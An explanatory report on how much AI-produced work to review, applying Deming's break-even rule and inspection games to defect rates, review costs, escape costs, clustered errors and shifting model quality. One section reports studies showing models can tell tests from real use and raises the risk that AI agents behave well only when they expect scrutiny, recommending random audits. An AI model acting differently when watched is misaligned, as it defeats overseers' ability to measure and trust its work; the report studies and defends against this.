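AI systems with similar average error rates can require different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 15 minutes per review, that difference adds 24 hours of work for every 1,000 tasks.

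## What if the producer responds to being checked?

The calculations so far assume that the defect rate doesn't depend on whether anyone inspects. That is reasonable when defects come from a worn tool or an honest mistake. But a supplier who saves money by skipping a step may skip it more often when nobody checks. The inspection policy then changes the defect rate p, and cost no longer rises or falls in a straight line with the share of items checked.

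Game theorists call such situations inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s, and lists later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring. It extends the ordinary statistical test to cases where the inspected side can manipulate the data to hide a violation. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers this problem for treaty inspectors who could examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line or seismic events that might be nuclear tests.

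### The basic game

In the simplest version, a producer makes one item and an inspector decides whether to check it, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. A shortcut earns the producer g if the inspector doesn't check and costs the producer L if the inspector catches it. Proper work earns nothing extra. A check costs the inspector k1 and always catches a shortcut, which saves k2, the cost of letting it through. The table uses g = $10, L = $90, k1 = $2 and k2 = $100.

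| | Producer works properly | Producer takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | Producer $0, inspector −$2 | Producer −$90, inspector −$2 |
| Inspector doesn't check | Producer $0, inspector $0 | Producer +$10, inspector −$100 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the inspector always checks, the producer works properly and the checks waste money. If the inspector then stops checking, the producer takes the shortcut and checking becomes worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, both choose at random with particular probabilities.

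Let q be the probability of a check and p the probability of a shortcut. The producer's average gain from a shortcut is

(1 − q)·g − q·L

If this is positive, the producer always takes the shortcut, and if it is negative, never. The producer is willing to mix only when it is zero, which happens at

q = g/(g + L)

The inspector is willing to mix only at Deming's break-even rate:

p = k1/k2

With the numbers above, the inspector checks 10% of items and the producer takes shortcuts on 2% of them. Deming treated p as a property of the supply that checking doesn't change. In the game, the producer's response to checking pushes p towards k1/k2, where checking everything and checking nothing have the same expected cost under Deming's rule.

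Each player's probability depends on the other player's payoffs, so a heavier penalty reduces checking but not shortcuts. If L rises from $90 to $190, the inspector needs to check only 5% of items, but the producer still takes shortcuts on 2%. If L stays at $90 and a check costs $1 instead of $2, shortcuts fall to 1% and the checking rate stays at 10%.

With the original numbers, random checks cost the inspector an average of $2 an item, the same as full inspection, because the producer takes shortcuts at exactly the break-even rate.

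### Announcing the checking rate

The inspector can do much better by announcing a checking rate and sticking to it. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, assumed that the inspector could announce a random strategy in advance. The inspector could move first because the other side had already promised to comply and couldn't openly threaten to break its word. The producer then responds to the announced rate.

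| Announced checking rate | Average gain from a shortcut | Producer's response | Inspector's cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 | Always takes the shortcut | $100.00 |
| 5% | $5 | Always takes the shortcut | $95.10 |
| 9% | $1 | Always takes the shortcut | $91.18 |
| 11% | −$1 | Works properly | $0.22 |
| 100% | −$90 | Works properly | $2.00 |

Checking 11% of the items costs the inspector an average of 22 cents per item, about a ninth of the cost of full inspection, and no defects escape. This spot check beats both of Deming's policies, even though all the items look alike, because it also affects the items nobody checks. In the earlier calculations, checking had no such effect.

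At an inspection rate of exactly 10%, the producer is indifferent between complying and not. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves that full compliance is the only consistent outcome at that rate, because otherwise the inspector could announce a slightly higher one. In practice a cautious inspector would check well over 10%, since checking another ten percentage points costs only 20 cents an item, while falling just short of 10% costs more than $90.

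The promise is hard to keep. Once the producer works properly, every check costs $2 and finds nothing, so a manager will be tempted to cut the programme. If the producer expects that, the announcement loses its effect and the players are back in the basic game. Von Stengel describes an inspector who leaves the decision to a "roulette wheel" or another random device whose probability the other side can verify. A contract or a law that fixes the rate could also make the promise credible.

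### Why the checks must be unpredictable

The inspector should publish the rate but not which items will be checked. If the inspector checks every tenth item, the producer can do those properly and take the shortcut on the other nine. In the example, that would cost the inspector $90.20 an item. Unpredictable checks at the same 10% rate would deter the shortcuts and cost 20 cents an item.

Checking at random is harder when the inspector has a fixed number of checks and the other side can count them. Dresher solved a game of this kind, and *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, retells it with a customs inspector and a smuggler. Suppose the inspector can search on one of the next ten nights. The smuggler has one cargo and learns of the search when it happens. The smuggler gains 1 by landing the cargo unseen, loses 1 if the inspector catches it, and gets nothing by giving up.

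If the inspector gives every night an equal chance, the smuggler can wait for the search and land the cargo afterwards, which works nine times in ten. The inspector does better to search with probability 1/(n + 1) when n nights remain. Each of the first nine nights then has a 1/11 chance of being searched, and there is a 2/11 chance that the inspector has not yet used the search when the last night comes. A smuggler who waits now succeeds nine times in 11. One who lands the cargo on the first night does no better, with an average gain of 10/11 minus 1/11, or 9/11.

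One search in ten nights is a weak deterrent even with the best timing. Von Stengel found that when the inspector commits to a strategy, the other side complies as long as any inspections remain and breaks the rules once they have run out. If a buyer checks ten lots a month and producers can see that all ten checks are used by the 20th, the checks deter nobody for the rest of the month. A heavier penalty helps in this game because it lets the inspector hold the search back for longer. If the smuggler's penalty is 9 instead of 1, waiting succeeds only nine times in 19.

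Von Stengel also extended the game to a violator who can act several times. The inspector's best probability of checking depends on how many periods and inspections are left and on the size of the penalty, but not on how many violations have already succeeded. This is useful because an inspector seldom knows which violations succeeded in the periods without a check.

### An experiment with tax audits

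Tax authorities face a version of this problem because they audit few returns and taxpayers can underreport their income. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a field experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, telling some that their next return would certainly be audited and others that the chance was 50%.

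The audits found that people had concealed about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others also report to the tax authority, but roughly 40% of the income that only the taxpayer reports. Both the earlier audits and the letters then raised self-reported income, and the letters promising a certain audit had the larger effect. Neither changed the income that others also reported.

This fits the main idea of the game. Where an employer has already reported a salary, concealing it is almost bound to fail, so an audit adds no deterrence. Where the authority depends on the taxpayer's word, a higher chance of an audit makes people report more. The details fit less well. If every taxpayer had faced the same gain and penalty, the response would have jumped at one audit rate, as it does in the table above. People evidently differ in what they stand to gain, and perhaps in how far they believed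 the letter. The experiment also measured how audit threats affect tax returns, and a factory's suppliers may react more or less strongly than taxpayers.

### Motives and penalties

The game assumes a producer who takes every shortcut that pays on average, but the chapter *Inspector Leadership* notes that in practice the inspected side acts legally in the vast majority of cases. If many suppliers would do proper work without any checks, the formula overstates how much checking they need. But an inspector who can't tell these suppliers from the others has to check everyone at the same rate, and a rate just high enough to deter a producer who would gain $10 from a shortcut won't deter one who would gain $20. With the same $90 penalty, deterring the second producer takes a rate above 18%.

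Producers also make honest mistakes, which the threat of punishment cannot prevent. Suppose the inspector can tell mistakes from shortcuts and punishes only shortcuts, and 1% of properly made items are still defective. Checking 11% of items then costs $1.11 an item, including 89 cents from mistakes in unchecked items, while full inspection costs $2. If 4% of properly made items are defective, checking 11% costs $3.78 an item, so full inspection is cheaper. Deterrence therefore sets a minimum rate of checking, and Deming's rule applies to the remaining items. The inspector should check none of them if honest mistakes are rarer than k1/k2 and all of them if mistakes are more common.

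A low checking rate deters shortcuts only if the penalty is large relative to the gain. If a producer who gains $10 from a shortcut loses only $10 when caught, the inspector must check more than half of the items. If the producer only has to redo the item at no extra cost, L is zero and no rate below 100% deters shortcuts.

Missed defects make checking a weaker deterrent, just as a smaller penalty would, because the producer cares about the chance of being caught. If a check catches the shortcut only 30% of the time, the inspector in the example has to check more than a third of the items, at a cost of about 67 cents an item. If a check catches it less than 10% of the time, even checking every item won't deter the producer.

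### How far a trained AI model fits the game

An AI model doesn't lose money when a reviewer rejects its work, but rewards and penalties in training do change the model. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of the game to training. One model, the solver, answers a problem, and another, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the answer. The equilibrium has the same structure as in the basic game, so a stronger penalty for bad answers reduces auditing and leaves the share of bad answers unchanged.

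Agarwal and colleagues use the word "incentive" only to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely, not that the model reasons about its rewards. Training also changes a model gradually, so the solver and auditor may not settle at the equilibrium and may be unable to reach some combinations of behaviour. The researchers therefore kept adjusting the rewards as the two models changed. In a programming experiment with the language model Qwen2.5-7B, this cut hallucinated answers by as much as 52% compared with their best alternatives. This is early evidence, since it comes from one small model on tasks where a computer can test the answer.

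After training, a company usually runs the model without changing it. Rejecting an answer then has no effect on later ones unless someone uses the rejections for more training, so the checking rate can't deter defects. If the model also can't tell which work will be checked, its defect rate is the same for checked and unchecked work, as Deming assumed.

Some models may be able to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 language models distinguished transcripts of the two better than chance, scoring 0.76 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. The study did not measure whether models act on this ability.

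If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a defect rate measured on test problems could understate or overstate the rate in ordinary work. Reviewers can reduce this risk by randomly sampling ordinary work after it is finished, since nothing in the task then shows which items they will check. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) likewise recommends random audits in addition to audits triggered by warning signs, so that AI agents don't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

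The game describes the people who deliver AI work better than it describes the AI model. A contractor who sends a client an AI draft without reading it saves an hour but risks losing the client, and can respond to an announced checking rate as Maschler assumed.

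## What happens to the costs when AI does the work?

An item of AI work is anything a person can accept or reject as a unit. In software it is usually a pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague reviews before it goes into the main version. In an office it may be a contract, a spreadsheet or a report. The defect rate p is the share of items containing an error that matters, k1 is mostly the reviewer's time, and k2 is the damage an error does once people rely on the work.

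The cost of producing an item does not appear in k1/k2 because the company has already paid it by the time someone decides whether to review the item. A report that took an expert seven hours and one that an AI model wrote for less than a dollar need the same treatment if their defect rates, review costs and escape costs are the same. Cheaper production is therefore not in itself a reason to review more or less.

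Cheaper drafting does have indirect effects. A company that can produce drafts for almost nothing will produce more of them, and someone has to find time to review them. Redoing a bad draft may also become cheaper. And a draft that cost almost nothing is easy to throw away, an option Deming's model leaves out.

### Release, review or discard

Deming's factory needed a good part for every product, so it had to replace the bad ones. Much AI work is optional, and a company can simply not use it. Suppose that a company earns $40 from each item it releases, that 10% of the items are bad, and that each bad one then costs it $1,000. The reviewer finds every bad item, and the company drops those. If v is the value of an item, the average results are

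- release unchecked: v − p·k2
- review: (1 − p)·v − k1
- discard: 0

Releasing an item unchecked loses an average of $60. With a $30 review, the company gains an average of $6 per item, because it earns $40 on nine items in ten but pays to review all ten. With a $40 review, it loses an average of $4 per item, so it should discard the item without reviewing it. The table gives the average result per item at other defect rates.

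| Defect rate | Release unchecked | Review at $30 | Review at $40 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20.00 | $9.20 | −$0.80 | Release |
| 10% | −$60.00 | $6.00 | −$4.00 | Review at $30, otherwise discard |
| 30% | −$260.00 | −$2.00 | −$12.00 | Discard |

Reviewing an item is better than releasing it unreviewed when p is above k1/(k2 − v), or 3.1% for the $30 review. This is slightly above Deming's break-even rate of 3% because dropping a bad item also gives up its $40. Reviewing is better than discarding when p is below 1 − k1/v, or 25%. Above that rate, the good items that pass review are worth less than the reviewer's time costs.

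In this example, a review that costs more than $38.40 is not the best choice at any defect rate. The company should release the items if fewer than 4% are bad and discard them if more are. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for readers who can ignore, trust or verify papers written by AI. Missed errors also make discarding more attractive. If the $30 reviewer catches only 70% of the bad items, the gain of $6 becomes a loss of $22.80.

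Production cost does matter before anyone has made the item. When a perfect review costs $30, the company should ask for a draft only if the draft costs less than $6.

### How often AI work is defective

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest measurements for professional documents. It is a study by OpenAI, which makes some of the models tested. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations and completed each one themselves. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI and human versions without knowing which was which. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, up from 12.5% for the older GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and the experts judged 47.6% of its work as good as the human version or better.

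An AI version that loses such a comparison may still be usable, so Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the GPT-5 work that had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of the ratings the new expert preferred the AI version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". Those were for work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis.

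These figures give three very different values of p for the same model. The last column divides the study's average review cost, $86, by each value of p. A perfect review pays for itself when the escape cost is higher than the result.

| What counts as a defect | Approximate share of GPT-5's work | Review pays if an escape costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the expert's version | 61% | $140 |
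| Bad or catastrophic | 18% | $490 |
| Catastrophic | 2% | $4,700 |

Deming avoided this problem with parts by calling a part bad only if it made the product fail. For AI work, a manager has to make sure p and k2 refer to the same errors. Multiplying the 61% by the cost of a catastrophe would overstate the expected loss from catastrophes about 33 times.

The defect rate in ordinary office work could be higher or lower than these figures. The tasks came with full instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened them and left out context. Models also did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours. But each successive OpenAI model tested had a higher win rate, so later models probably make fewer errors on the same tasks.

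METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often people reject AI-written code that has already passed automated tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, took pull requests that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 of them, most of which had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

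The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the share is between a half and two thirds.

A company that treats passing the tests as proof of quality would therefore badly misjudge p. But the maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they didn't work or broke other code, and these faults have very different escape costs. The agents also had only one attempt, without the feedback a human developer would get. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR cautions that its results do not show a fundamental limit on what the agents can do.

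### What a review costs

In the GDPval study, software recorded that experts took an average of 109 minutes to judge a piece of work the first time they saw the task, which cost $86 at typical wages for the occupation. Doing the task took an expert 404 minutes on average, worth $361, so reviewing cost about a quarter as much as doing the work.

The study also estimated the cost of having an expert try GPT-5 once, review the result, and do the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The model costs about 76 cents a task and the review costs $86. In 61% of cases, doing the task by hand costs another $361, which brings the average total to about $307. Producing the draft is 474 times cheaper than an expert's work, but the whole procedure is only 1.18 times cheaper, because the expert's time accounts for all but 76 cents of the total.

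With GPT-4o, the same procedure costs about $402, more than not using AI. An AI draft is worth reviewing only if the win rate is above 24%, which is the $86 review cost divided by the expert's $361. This is the discard rule from the earlier example, with $361 as the value of a good draft.

The researchers also calculated the cost if the expert asks GPT-5 for a new draft after each failure instead of doing the task by hand. If every new draft has the same 39% chance of success, the average cost falls to about $222. The chance for later drafts is a guess. An expert who adjusts the instructions may do better, as Patwardhan and colleagues expect, but the model may also have failed because it can't do the task.

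The break-even rate can fall when redoing work gets cheaper. If a bad item has to be redone whenever anyone finds the error, the cost of redoing it cancels, as the cost of replacement parts did in Deming's proof. But if the company redoes only the bad items that a reviewer catches, the break-even rate is k1/(k2 − r), where r is the cost of redoing an item, as in Satō's example. With k1 at $86 and k2 at $1,000, the rate falls from 13.5% to 11.1% when the cost of redoing falls from $361 to $222, so review becomes worthwhile for slightly better work.

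Averages hide large differences between kinds of work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool pays for itself even with full review when checking is much cheaper than producing, as when it copies figures from a form into fields. It doesn't pay for itself in work that depends on judgement, where checking costs nearly as much as deciding. A lawyer checking a legal opinion, for example, may have to repeat most of the research.

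Measurements for code are less direct. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares pull requests at a software company with several hundred engineers. It compares those the company labelled as written by AI with others by the same developer in the same month, allowing for size. After the company set a target for AI use in mid-2025, the AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to approval or closure and drew about 9% more human comments. That time includes waiting, so the reviewers' own working time may have risen by more or less than 20%.

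The number of review rounds did not differ in that company, but a study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Neither result suggests that AI code takes a person less work to review than human code.

AI may still lower k1 by doing some of the reviewing. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, argues that language models have become better at both writing and refereeing papers, and have perhaps improved more at refereeing. If so, the break-even rate will fall and more review will be worthwhile.

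*Counting the Bandages* tested how an AI reviewer responds to costs. The instructions counted each look-up as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. Checking a whole draft took nine look-ups, or 27 minutes, so full checking would save time when more than 4.5% of drafts had an error. The researchers told the reviewer the error rate, and in almost every case it checked nothing or everything, switching from nothing to everything near 4.5%. But this policy did not minimize the total time, because checking only part of a draft could also save time.

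In the same paper, drafts from Haiku, a small model, followed by a review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as unreviewed drafts from the larger model Sonnet. No errors escaped either way. The test covered only 20 cases, but it shows how a company can lose money by choosing the cheaper producer. Deming's rule doesn't include the price of a draft, but better drafts can lower p enough to make the review unnecessary.

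### More work for the same reviewers

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied asked engineers to use AI to double their pull requests per person within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and the company's total grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had twice as many pull requests to review.

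The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments each month, but gave twice as many approvals without comment.

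The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The reviews the company gave up may not have been preventing many escapes, in which case it was right to drop them, or the automated reviews may have caught as much as people had. He and colleagues point out that these signals miss service failures, slow damage to the code and any defect that nobody has yet noticed. The figures therefore rule out a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show whether k2 times the number of extra escapes is less than the cost of the reviewers' time saved.

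The growth in output is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI raised output per person by about 1.5 times. They regard the company as a nearly ideal case, since it had many new projects and no limits on AI spending.

AI can increase the amount of code developers write by much more than the number of products they release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with records of their use of AI tools. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. The total gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. The 180% gain in saved changes corresponded to gains of 50% in the number of projects and 30% in published releases.

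Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work later in the process, which AI doesn't easily replace. This work includes review, but also design, testing and deciding what to build. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that if AI work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work, the mix shifts towards AI by only about 2.5%. They found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

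That last result suggests that some of the extra output is worth little to anyone. Cheap production would lead to this, because a draft worth $5 is not worth making at $50 but may be at 50 cents. With v at $5, a $10 review costs more than the item is worth, so such items should go out unchecked if errors in them are harmless, and otherwise not at all. An employer that counts pull requests or documents as output gives its staff a reason to release low-value items.

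A growing queue also raises the effective k1 of the items that do matter. *Queue & AI* (2026) builds this into a model of reviewing. The reviewer has an estimate of the chance that a draft contains an error, and each minute of review removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk. The reviewer should continue until another minute no longer prevents enough expected loss to cover what that minute is worth elsewhere. If θ is that worth, κ is the rate at which review removes risk and K is the escape cost, the stopping point is a remaining risk of

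θ/(κ·K)

A draft whose risk starts below this level isn't worth reviewing. Suppose K is $1,000, a minute is worth $1, and review removes the remaining risk at a rate of 5% a minute. The stopping point is then 2%, and a draft with a 10% risk should get about 32 minutes of review. If the queue grows until a minute is worth $2, the stopping point rises to 4% and the same draft should get about 18 minutes. Drafts with a risk between 2% and 4%, which used to get some review, now get none.

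### What an escaped error costs

k2 is the hardest of the three quantities to measure. In his 1971 speech in New Delhi, Deming warned that unreliable inspection can lose future business, and added that "no one can calculate the cost of a defective item" once it is on the market. He could still use his formula in factories because a final test caught defects before they reached the market. AI work often has no final test, so the client, the patient or the court is the first to discover the error.

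The cost of an error also depends on what the AI can do. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* contrasts a chatbot that invents a paragraph, which is annoying, with an agent that moves money or deletes a database. The essay links to an April 2026 *New York Times* report about an AI hallucination, or invented content, at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Correcting an invented passage costs a law firm little, but if a client takes its next case elsewhere because of it, the firm could lose thousands of times more and may never learn why.

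A few large losses can therefore account for most of the average. Suppose that 16% of a company's AI reports are bad and another 2% are catastrophic, which are roughly the shares for GPT-5 above, and that a bad report costs the company $300 and a catastrophic one $20,000. The expected loss is $448 a report, and $400 of it comes from the catastrophic 2%. A review that finds all the bad reports but misses the catastrophic ones would save $48 a report, less than the $86 it costs.

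Rare losses also make a company's records misleading. Suppose 999 in 1,000 escapes cost $100 each and the other one costs $1 million, for an average of about $1,100. A company with 200 escapes a year has an 82% chance of avoiding the large loss that year. It would then estimate k2 at $100 from its records. If a review costs $5, the company will calculate a break-even rate of 5%, when the true rate is below 0.5%. With 2% of its items bad, it will review nothing and lose an average of $22 an item to save $5.

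The calculation in GDPval has the same gap. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive in some fields. In effect, they calculate their figure of 1.18 as if the expert's review finds every unsatisfactory draft.

A manager may not need an exact figure, though. Review starts to pay for itself when the escape cost exceeds k1 divided by p, so the manager only has to judge whether the real cost is higher or lower than that. For GPT-5's catastrophic errors, the threshold was about $4,700. A wrong diagnosis or advice that amounts to fraud would usually cost more, so where such errors are possible, reviewing everything at $86 is cheaper even at a 2% error rate, provided the reviewer can recognise them. For work that is merely less polished than an expert's, $140 may be more than the difference is worth. The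 hard cases are in between, such as a report that might be thrown away or might become the basis of a large investment.

### Who pays for the error

Deming's factory paid for both the inspection and the repair. With AI work, inspection and repair often fall to different people. *AI Debt* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that people who don't check their AI output leave judges, teachers, clients and colleagues to check, correct or reject it. The user may then save time even though the work as a whole takes longer.

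Suppose the company bears only $200 of the $1,000 escape cost for the earlier item, which is worth $40, has a 10% defect rate and takes $30 to review. Releasing an item unchecked now earns the company an average of $20, while reviewing it still earns $6, so the company will release everything. Other people lose an average of $80 per item, for a combined loss of $60. The defect rate at which the company would start to review has risen from 3.1% to about 19%. The company's calculation is correct, but its k2 includes only its own losses from a defect instead of everyone's.

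*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a theoretical model of an economy with capable AI agents, comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. More computing power steadily lowers the cost of automation, but verification depends on scarce experts and on how long it takes to find out whether the work was right. A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years. The main market failure in the model occurs when a task is cheap to automate but costs more to verify than a firm is willing to pay. The firm then gains by releasing the work unverified and leaving much of the risk to others.

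Their cost of verification differs slightly from Deming's k1 because it includes the period during which the expert remains responsible for an undetected error. Deming would count the damage from that period in k2. A long delay before errors come to light therefore doesn't always make review less worthwhile. If an error does more harm the longer it stays hidden, early review is worth more, provided the reviewer can find the error without waiting for the outcome.

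The same split occurs inside a company. A reviewer who skims a long change to a program saves their own time, but the company or its customers bear the cost of a missed defect, perhaps months later. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls shallow review the rational response when the consequences feel remote, even for someone who intends to be careful. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who checks AI output and finds an error has to redo the task. Workers therefore have a reason not to check if redoing the task would take an evening and they would get little of the blame for a missed error.

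Catalini and colleagues propose liability rules that make firms pay for rare, large losses. Such a rule can work without shifting the whole cost to the firm. In the example, the company would start reviewing once it bore more than 34% of the $1,000. If a review cost $40, the company would discard the items once it bore more than 40%. But no rule can make a firm pay more than it owns, so a small firm whose AI agent could cause $50 million of damage will still review too little unless an insurer or a customer requires more review.

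## Do AI errors meet the rule's conditions?

Who pays for an escaped error determines k2, but the rule also needs a defect rate to compare with k1/k2. That rate has to be steady and known, and the items have to be independent and alike. Deming could check a supplier's control chart for these conditions. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI work usually doesn't meet them, though a company can sometimes save money as a result.

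### Independence: errors that arrive in groups

One flaw in a model or a prompt can spoil every item of a kind without affecting the rest. Suppose an AI system has produced 10,000 items, 200 for each of 50 task types. Reviewing an item costs $3 and an escaped defect costs $100, so the break-even rate is 3%. Because of a badly written prompt, 60% of the items of one type are defective, while the items of every other type are fine. The average defect rate is 1.2%, well below break-even, so following the rule means checking none.

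| Policy | Cost of review | Cost of escapes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check none | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Check all | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Check five of each type, then the rest of any type with a defect | $1,329 | $120 | $1,449 |

Checking five items of each type costs $750. If the reviewer finds a defect, checking the other 195 items of that type costs $585. The $120 comes from the roughly 1% chance that all five items from the bad type look fine. Five is the best number here, but checking four or six would cost less than $80 more. The plan is cheaper than checking nothing as long as more than about one type in 750 has a fault this bad.

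Even if 0.5% of the other types' items are defective, the sampling plan costs about $6,800, compared with $16,900 for checking none and $30,000 for checking all.

The saving depends on labelling the items by task type. If someone shuffled the 10,000 items and removed those labels, each item would have the same 1.2% chance of being defective. Finding a bad item in a sample would then reveal almost nothing about the others, and checking none would again be the cheapest policy. A company that wants to benefit from clustered errors therefore has to record what its items have in common, such as the prompt, the model version and the source of the data. Even then, the errors may share a feature that nobody thought to record, such as a contract payment in a foreign currency.

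*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) measured this kind of clustering in AI coding agents. Four models each attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified five times. GPT-5 solved the task in 44% of its attempts. If its failures had been spread at random, it would have failed all five attempts on about three tasks, but it did so on 19. Some tasks are harder than others, which explains part of the difference. However, GPT-5's wrong solutions to the same task were also much more alike than its solutions to different tasks, which suggests that it repeated the same misreading. All four models failed every attempt at eight of the tasks. A faulty test that rejects correct solutions would produce the same pattern, so the benchmark may be responsible for some of the clustering.

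A reviewer learns little by rerunning the same model and comparing the results, because five matching answers may all contain the same mistake.

Using another company's model helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

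Shared errors can severely weaken majority voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of the 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The researchers attribute many of these errors to attractive wrong options, which might tempt people as well, but the reason doesn't matter for the cost calculation. A company that splits its work between two AI providers can't assume that their errors are unrelated.

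### Stability: rates that move

A trained model's defect rate could in principle be steadier than a factory's, because fatigue and staff turnover don't affect it. But the people who run the model keep changing the software around it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in the spring of 2026 that made its coding assistant worse for some users.

| Change | In force | Effect |
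|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the assistant less intelligent |
| Bug in a feature meant to save time | 26 March to 10 April | In sessions that had been idle for over an hour, the model kept losing its earlier reasoning |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | 3% drop in one evaluation |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague decline. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The instruction to keep answers short had gone through several weeks of internal testing, but the 3% drop appeared only when engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt one at a time.

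The servers can also cause the change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes intermittently worse answers in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. According to InfoQ (2025), one bug sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in the worst hour. Notes by snowan, in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, add that the share started at 0.8% and that the routing was "sticky", so users affected once kept getting worse answers. One customer could therefore have had many bad answers while another had none.

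A customer may not be able to tell that the model has changed. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's accuracy shifted between snapshots although the version label stayed the same.

The defect rate can also change with the work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models from six companies answer questions about an invented set of financial documents. The models saw either only the documents they needed or a full folder that also included irrelevant ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 85.2% of questions correctly with the clean set and 67.5% with the full folder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 82.9% to 78.9%. With the full folder, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered every question that took two linked look-ups, but only two thirds of those that took five.

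Suppose a company has only these two kinds of question and a break-even rate of 3%. If 5% of the questions take five look-ups, about 1.7% of the answers will be wrong, and the company should check none. If that share rises to 20%, about 6.7% will be wrong, and the company should check them all, even if the model and the prompt stay the same. These error rates are rough because the test had only 41 questions, each asked three times, and Sánchez found that some of the paper's conclusions depended on how the grading software judged the answers.

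### What a control chart for AI work needs

A control chart needs a regular random sample of ordinary finished work. Suppose a company reviews 200 items a week and normally finds two defective (1%). With the usual limits of three standard deviations, seven or more defective items in a week is a signal. If the true rate rises to 3%, each weekly sample has about a 39% chance of giving that signal, so the company will notice after two or three weeks on average. If the rate doubles to 2%, noticing will take about nine weeks. By comparison, each of Anthropic's three faults in the spring of 2026 was gone within five weeks.

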